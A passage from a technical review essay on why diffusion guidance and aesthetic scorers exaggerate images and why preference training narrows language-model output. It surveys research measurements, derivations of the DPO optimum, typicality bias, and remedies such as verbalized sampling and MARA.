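In this example, both samplers narrow and exaggerate more than the target does.

Samplers can exaggerate even when the target doesn't. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) considered two classes of data that never overlap. Every point then fits its own class with certainty, so p(c|x) is 1 throughout the class and the target is the same for every w. Guided samples still piled up at the edge of the class furthest from the other one, which the paper describes as a drift towards "archetypes". The classes overlap once enough noise is added, so guidance pushes the sample away from the other class during the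 early, noisy steps of sampling. Chidambaram and colleagues also analysed two overlapping normal classes with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 1. A sample guided towards the first class lands beyond √(w − 1) with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows, so when w is large enough, samples usually land far above the class mean.

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance lowers the entropy of DDIM's output for mixtures of any number of normal distributions. It also proves that guidance makes samples from either sampler fit the intended class more clearly when the classes are sufficiently distinct. With three classes in a line, the effect on fit was more complicated and changed abruptly as the guidance weight rose. All these proofs concern simple distributions with perfectly known scores, so they establish the direction of the effect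 but give little indication of its size in a real generator.

### Why strong guidance over-saturates colours

In real generators, the most visible exaggeration is in colour. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, generated images from 100 captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that higher guidance weights made the latent vectors longer and the colours more saturated. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, measured saturation at three weights for ordinary guidance, their own modification and an earlier one, APG.

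| Model | Guidance weight | Saturation, ordinary guidance | Saturation, APG | Saturation, Song and Lai's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

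Tripling the guidance weight raised saturation by about a quarter but barely changed an automatic score for how well images matched their prompts. The score fell from 16.75 to 16.63 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and rose from 17.13 to 17.38 for Stable Diffusion XL.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Jin and colleagues attribute it to the growing length of the latent. At each step, the model in effect produces two estimates of the finished image, one with the prompt and one without, and guidance adds (w − 1) times the difference between them to the prompted estimate. If the prompt describes something at the outer edge of the data, this addition moves the latent outwards, and longer latents decode to more saturated images. Jin and colleagues instead rotate the prompted estimate towards the prompt without extending it. The rotation still strengthens the prompt's influence, but the result can't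 be more than √2 times as long as the original prompted estimate.

Song and Lai blame over-saturation on small corrections that accumulate. In broad areas of colour, the model may nudge a pixel in the same direction at every step. Ten nudges of 0.01 add up to 0.1, and a guidance weight of 15 turns that into 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white. In areas of fine detail, the corrections change sign and largely cancel. When Song and Lai removed fine detail during generation, the images were still over-saturated. Removing the slowly changing parts of the broad colour signal reduced the over-saturation, while removing the quickly changing parts did not and sometimes ruined the image. Their fix halves the slowly changing parts before guidance amplifies them.

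APG splits the guidance correction into a part parallel to the model's current prediction and a part perpendicular to it, then shrinks the parallel part. The parallel part mostly makes the prediction longer, so this is close to Jin and colleagues' account. The accumulation account may be compatible with both, since repeated nudges in the same direction would also lengthen the latent. All three fixes weaken guidance in some respect, so the success of any one of them doesn't show which explanation is right. At a weight of 15, APG and Song and Lai's method both slightly lowered the prompt-matching score on both models.

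Theorists offer another explanation, which better fits images that are distorted and not merely vivid. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, proved that, for a broad class of mixtures, guided samples end up close to the range of the real data at any weight of 1 or more if the scores are exact and the steps fine enough. They therefore attribute implausible images to errors in the learned scores or to coarse steps. Chidambaram and colleagues describe how score errors could cause distortion. Under strong guidance, a sample first leaves the range of the data and then returns, and a small error in the scores outside that range can stop it from returning. They suggest using the largest weight at which the sample stays within the range throughout. Better scores would prevent the distortion but probably not the exaggeration, since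 a sample can sit at the very edge of the real range without leaving it.

### The "AI look" and the scorers behind it

People who complain of the "AI look" usually mean shiny, bright images with waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, describes the look as having soft textures, excessive contrast and boring compositions. Guidance could explain some of the colour and contrast, but it doesn't obviously explain the waxy skin or blurred backgrounds. Those more likely come from the software that developers use to judge whether an image is attractive.

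Such a scorer, or reward model, predicts how highly people would rate an image. Developers use scorers to select training images and to provide the reward in later training, which adjusts the generator to produce images that score higher. A common one is the LAION aesthetics predictor. According to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. Its input is an embedding from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Because the model is linear, a given change in the embedding changes the score by the same amount whatever the image shows. Krea reported in 2025 that the predictor is strongly biased towards pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Researchers still use it as a reward, for example in *Density-Aware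 Reward Scaling* (2026).

Newer scorers learn from comparisons between images, and the way developers select this data can remove minority tastes. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this happened with the scorer HPSv3. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only image pairs for which confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95%. This filter excluded pairs that divided opinion, which are the most likely to include unconventional images.

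Krea's explanation for the AI look is similar. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model tuned on their pooled ratings suits neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises the company's advice as choosing a clear artistic direction, and reports that fewer than a million excellent images were enough for strong gains. In July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX generators, released a model built this way. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and presents it as a way to avoid the oversaturated AI look. Black Forest Labs says it matched closed models such as FLUX1.1 pro in human preference tests. Those tests measured appeal, not variety, and a model tuned to one team's taste may avoid the common look but still produce images that resemble one another.

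The look persisted in other generators. Krea (2026) wrote in May that most models still tend to give users something "polished, safe, and nice". For its next model, the company changed the data as well as the tuning. According to *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, it used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, since an ordinary filter would also reject deliberate motion blur. It also excluded generated images from pretraining, because even a small proportion biased the output.

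Aesthetic tuning may not always make things worse. In their report, the model often produced highly saturated images before any tuning, and training on a small, hand-picked set of attractive images reduced the saturation. They also describe a final round of reward training, done without guidance, that soon brought unguided images much closer to guided ones. If reward training can build the effects of guidance into a model, turning guidance off afterward won't necessarily undo them.

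Krea 2 also has a separate language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. When Lee and colleagues rewarded it for the quality of the resulting images, it tended to settle on one safe house style. They added a reward for variety among images from the same prompt, and found that variety quickly collapsed if they let its weight shrink too far. They give no figures, but this is fairly direct evidence that rewarding quality can narrow output unless something counteracts it.

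### When the user wants an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested whether scorers can recognise an image that is unattractive on purpose. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs to request flaws such as poor lighting, clashing colours or blur. Generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. Each scorer received the rewritten caption and both images, and should have scored the matching image higher. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which image matched the rewritten caption.

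| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the matching image |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. The first two scorers measure only how well an image matches a text, and several of the others were developed from them, so poor caption comprehension probably doesn't explain the failures. But the bias varies widely between scorers, and PickScore did as well as GPT-5, which chose correctly 85.3% of the time. A scorer designed to reward beauty is also arguably working as intended when it marks down a blurry picture. Guo and colleagues accept this but object to that design goal. Their objection is strongest when such a scorer is used to train a generator that is also supposed to follow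 instructions.

The result was similar for faces. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then used scoring models to rate both versions against a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the matching face the higher score 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

The bias also extends to human work. HPSv3, whose scores mostly run from 0 to 15, scored 2,928 real photographs with deliberate flaws an average of 5.9 points lower than clean generated images of the same content, even though the prompts described the flaws. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 in a ranking of image generators. This comparison is less direct because the generators worked from different prompts.

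Generators tuned with such scorers had more trouble producing unattractive images. Guo and colleagues measured how far the HPSv3 score fell when they switched from the original caption to the rewritten one, where a larger fall means that the generator did more of what the caption requested. The score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1 dev but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version with further aesthetic tuning. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's image from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its image from the original did. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore reduced the fall from 5.2 points to 2.8, though it did not significantly reduce how often the model succeeded. FLUX.1 Krea, at 4.4 points, responded more than the other FLUX models, and Google's Nano Banana responded most of all, at 9.4. A polished default is therefore not an unavoidable feature of capable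 generators. (A later section takes up how varied the newest image models are.)

### Which concepts generators exaggerate and omit

A scorer's bias concerns broad qualities such as brightness. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for much more specific differences. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection widely used for training, and generated new images from the same captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image by a few active entries in a long list of features, gave them 32,000 visual concepts to compare. For each concept k they calculated

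δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A δ of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. They called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

All four models exaggerated some concepts and suppressed others, but the distributions leaned towards suppression. The models exaggerated palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which often came out almost solid black. They suppressed bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, even when the caption mentioned it. Concepts that are rare in real images tended to be the most exaggerated or suppressed. This pattern fits hyper-typicality better than uniform exaggeration would, because the models lost unusual content and exaggerated some familiar content.

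The omissions were partly specific to each model. Kandinsky, for instance, left out pans that the other three drew correctly. The δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for its close relative 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case of only one model exaggerating a concept, which suggests a shared cause such as the training data or guidance. The study compared finished images, so its results can't distinguish between these causes, and all four models are now old.

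It also reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, a form of training on human preferences, brought the concepts in its images closer to those in the real images. This goes against the rest of the evidence on preference training. However, the test compared each generated image with the one real image that shared its caption, so a model that follows captions more faithfully will do well even if its images for any one caption are all very similar.

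## Why preference training favours the conventional answer

Preference training usually comes after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Judges compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind that wins. Judges tend to prefer familiar wording, which pulls the model towards conventional answers. Training also turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, and it amplifies the majority's taste when judges disagree. These two effects reduce variety, but they don't necessarily favour a conventional answer.

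### From paired judgements to a trained model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides preference training into three steps. Developers first collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask judges which is better. The judges were originally people, but developers increasingly use language models instead, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026).

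The second step is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The gap between two rewards should predict how often judges prefer one answer to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time.

In the third step, developers train the language model to earn high rewards without straying far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. They maximise

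average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the judgements, but it aims at the same optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. For any model π,

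average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so the total is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, that is, when π equals π*.

Dividing the optimal probability of one answer by that of another removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap divided by β. When β is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

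*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only if "collapse" means that a probability reaches exactly zero. Hardly any user will see an answer that the model gives one time in a million.

### Judges who prefer familiar text

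Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data would narrow a model even if the reward model and the training were perfect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect judges to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

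r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. A language model's log-probability serves as the measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so it cancels. The bias then has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

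To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and found that the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

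Suppose that three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that β = 0.1. With α = 0.57 the exponent is 6.7, and the probabilities become 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002. The effective number of choices falls from 2.6 to 1.07.

However, this example mixes two scales. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer has T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(βT).

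| Length of each answer | Exponent | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 0.966, 0.032, 0.002 |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 0.593, 0.266, 0.141 |
| 100 tokens | 1.057 | 0.510, 0.297, 0.193 |

The dramatic result therefore holds for one-word answers but not for paragraphs with the same three probabilities. The bias can still matter for real paragraphs, because their probabilities can differ far more than these do. In the HelpSteer pairs, being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42. With β = 0.1, training raises that factor to the tenth power, so the more typical answer's probability relative to its rival would be about 33 times what it was in the reference model.

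The argument assumes that two equally correct answers are equally good, but one may be clearer, which could make it both easier to predict and more helpful. Part of the estimated bias would then be a preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets with five base models and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 54–62% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the test couldn't distinguish typicality from quality. GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset, so the preference for probable text may not be purely human, although GPT-4 was itself trained on human preferences.

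If judges had no such bias, or if developers could subtract it from the reward, the exponent would return to 1 and this cause of narrowing would disappear. A larger β would only weaken the narrowing. The bias matters less when one answer is clearly better, because the difference in quality outweighs it. It therefore affects jokes and stories, which have many good answers, more than arithmetic.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

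GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the optimum can be narrow without any bias in the judges. They argue that the output is narrow because the model is trained towards a narrow target. Researchers often blame the KL penalty instead, because it is a reverse KL, which tends to settle on one peak. That tendency appears when a model can't match its target, and they argue that large models are flexible enough to come close.

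In their first case, the reference model assigns two answers equal probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other.

Some developers use forward KL as the penalty instead, hoping that it will preserve more variety. The optimum is then β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With only two answers, equally likely at first and with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the two formulas give these results:

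| β | Share of the better answer, reverse KL | Share of the better answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95% |
| 0.001 | All but about 1 in 10⁴³ | 99.5% |

Forward KL is much less extreme at low β, but it still leaves the second answer with only a 0.5% share. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about changing the divergence. They consider alternatives to reverse KL a neglected remedy for a common problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

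In the second case the answers have equal rewards, as is normal in mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reward factor then cancels out for any value of β. Training therefore leaves the odds between two correct answers as they were in the reference model, even when one uses a common method and the other a rare one.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, a stronger penalty β gives more weight to the reference probability, so the trained model may favour a familiar answer over a higher-scoring but unusual one. In one simulation, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the less familiar one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As expected, the trained model favoured the familiar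 answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original odds, so either the base model already leaned very heavily towards one number or training narrowed the output beyond the optimum.

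The size of the effect depends on the ratio of the reward gaps to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The narrowing would disappear if good answers had nearly equal rewards and the reference model already gave each a fair share of the probability. It would also be milder if training stopped well short of the optimum.

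### When judges disagree

The reward gap can also come from a split vote. Suppose a fraction p of judges prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is then the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the reference model considers A and B equally likely, the optimum is

π*(A) / π*(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1, the model gives an answer 99.9999% of the time if 80% of judges prefer it, and 88% of the time if 55% do. With β = 0.01, if 51% of judges prefer one of two synonyms, the model will use that synonym 98% of the time. This could be one source of model-specific habits, since a slight preference for a word among one laboratory's judges is enough to make the model rarely use the alternatives. Xiao and colleagues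 (2024) had earlier called this kind of amplification "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

The result assumes that all the judgements are combined into one reward and that nothing in the prompt shows whose taste applies. If the prompt identified the user's group and the reward depended on it, the model could give each group its own answer. Calling the result a fault also assumes that the model should reproduce the disagreement. That seems right for a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, but wrong when the minority made mistakes. Judges disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset used for the chat experiments, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be random error, which is useful to suppress.

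In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied whether a model trained towards one view can still give the other when asked. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours personal choice and one that favours the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six value dimensions. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also became less able to follow explicit instructions to take the other side. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty was weaker.

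In most failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default view unchanged. The main experiments show that a better prompt may not be enough to recover a view that training has suppressed. They used unanimous judgements, though, so they don't test how a narrow majority becomes a dominant one.

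Discussing this research, Skobelev and colleagues note that these effects are properties of the optimum itself, so collecting more judgements of the same kind wouldn't remove any of them. In fine-tuning on human answers, by contrast, more data moved variety towards the human level.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. A model that has narrowed to a single joke can't answer this request by repeating it five times, and its most likely response may be a varied list. Zhang and colleagues prove that the stated probabilities can recover the reference model's distribution, but the proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely and that its single response to the longer request describes that distribution well.

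Three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one was about an email from a friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised the average distance between embeddings by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. It kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity in one open model after DPO, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts. (The next section covers the losses at each stage of training.) Because average distance is a crude measure, the human ratings are useful. Annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

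| Task | Ordinary request | Request for a list | Request for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced almost all of the gain for jokes, but the probabilities accounted for most of the gain for poems and stories.

A later test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many valid answers and measured what share of those answers they gave. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% with a plain request for all the answers and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as the plain request or worse. The questions called for factual lists, so the result may not carry over to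 fiction, but it casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' claim that the probabilities are key to the method.

More varied output can make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then trained smaller models on worked solutions to them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training. Afterwards they averaged 30.6% with problems from ordinary requests, 34.3% with those from list requests and 36.1% with those from verbalized sampling. A version of verbalized sampling that asked for further batches within the same conversation raised the average to 37.5%.

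The method uses more computation, since the model has to generate five stories for a user who wants one. The basic version also reduced quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### Changing what training rewards

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead. The KL penalty combines two quantities: KL(π‖π_ref) equals the cross-entropy between π and π_ref minus the entropy of π. The cross-entropy is the average surprise of the model's answers under the reference model, so penalising it discourages strange text. Subtracting the entropy rewards variety. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, here called η, and the optimum becomes

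π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · e^(r(y)/η)

When η = β, this is the ordinary optimum. If the reference model is neutral between two answers and 80% of preferences favour one of them, the ordinary optimum with β = 0.1 produces that answer 99.9999% of the time. Doubling η to 0.2 lowers this to 99.9%, and raising η to 1 lowers it to exactly 80%.

However, a high η also weakens the protection against bad text. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the formula raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled sentence that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model becomes only four times less likely, unless the reward model penalises it. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high settings and that an intermediate value worked best.

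The method resembles raising the temperature, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens, so an odd token is less likely to derail the text. In tests with Mistral-7B, an open model, Slocum and colleagues paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off between the two than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every sampling method they tried in six.

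The extra variety also helped with some mathematics problems. When each model had 128 attempts, the method solved 10% more of the hardest group of grade-school problems than DPO, and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where repeating the most likely approach usually works.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, gives rare good answers a higher reward. It picks a threshold for what counts as good, and uses the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor. Every other good answer y then receives

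r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, an answer 20 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.3. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs now produced both almost equally often.

Results were more mixed on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model using two standard methods (GRPO and RLOO) and two versions of MARA. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of the answers.

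| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best quality scores and the most varied wording, but embeddings showed that its answers varied no more in meaning than those from the standard methods, and less than before training. A test on drug design had a similar result. In one task MARA found 6,834 promising molecules instead of 6,569, but a measure of how many structurally different groups they formed fell from 67 to 59. MARA also relies heavily on the reward model, because above the threshold the reference model no longer makes odd answers less likely. If the reward model scores a strange answer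 highly, training will make it as common as the other answers above the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The reward for an outcome then falls as the model produces it more often, and the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. An outcome with half the reward of another appears half as often, instead of almost never.

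Other methods change the training data. According to Song, DivPO selects answers that are both good and rare, while Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers to the same prompt. CRPO adds explicit rewards for novelty and surprise.

For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues' method lets developers set how often each view should appear, then trains the model to maximise reward while staying close to those proportions. In their experiments, this improved reward on one value dimension and brought the balance of views on another closer to the target. But the optimum within each view is the same as in ordinary preference training, so a model could split its answers evenly between two positions and still argue each in nearly the same words every time.

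## How much variety post-training removes from language models

Generated stories reuse a small stock of character names, which makes names a convenient measure of lost variety. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, counting variants such as versions with reasoning on. When a model chose names freely, two characters drawn at random from its stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as if it had picked from about 14 equally common names. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Léo. Léo is also the most popular name in the French birth register, but it accounts for only 0.7% of births. The comparison is rough because novelists don't name characters in proportion to births, but the gap is very large.

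These figures come from finished models, which the study did not compare with their own base models, so they don't measure how much of the narrowness came from post-training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite one direct link. Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern involving the name Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Measuring the loss of variety more generally requires comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

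### The first measurements

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only from about 120,000 posts with summaries. The other had the same training, followed by RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

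The RLHF version's summaries of the same post varied much less, both in wording and in meaning as measured with embeddings. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Variety between summaries of different posts also fell after RLHF, though much less. This suggests the model had picked up a somewhat uniform style that it used whatever the post was about. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the version without RLHF. This did not reduce variety between posts in wording or meaning, so choosing summaries the reward model scores highly does not by itself explain the drop between posts.

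When they repeated the comparison on models that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on outputs of about a sentence, and the answers were much longer, with RLHF making them longer still. The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that RLHF didn't reduce variety in these models.

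More surprisingly, they found that strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied. According to the formula in the previous section, a stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its more varied starting point. But the formula describes the end point of perfect training, and a real training run may stop somewhere else.

### Which stage removes the most

RLHF is only one part of post-training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked the loss of variety through every post-training stage of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, along three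 training routes from the same base model.

The Think route began with training on 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning from two other models, then used DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The Instruct route started from the Think model after its first stage and trained it on 2.2 million examples from more sources, without the reasoning, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's average distance.

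| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

No single stage accounts for the loss of variety. On the Think route, supervised fine-tuning removed so much that DPO had little left to remove, while on the Instruct route DPO removed much more. The study attributes the difference to the training examples, since Think's came from two teacher models, which write more alike than the larger group used for Instruct. This is plausible, because fine-tuning on human answers, described earlier, used the same training objective and moved variety towards the human level. But the two routes are hard to compare because Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, and its first stage regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.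 The broader examples also did not help in the end, as both routes finished with about a third of the base model's variety.

In Olmo 3, the last stage of the Think route slightly increased variety. By contrast, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study, NoveltyBench, in which every successive stage of post-training reduced it.

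The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers in a set, showed the same pattern as average distance. For sets of 16 answers, it fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Vocabulary, however, became more varied, and a score for distinct word sequences in the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons. It also solved only 50–61% of a set of grade-school math problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Skipping the first two stages therefore preserved variety but considerably reduced quality.

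### Tasks that call for randomness

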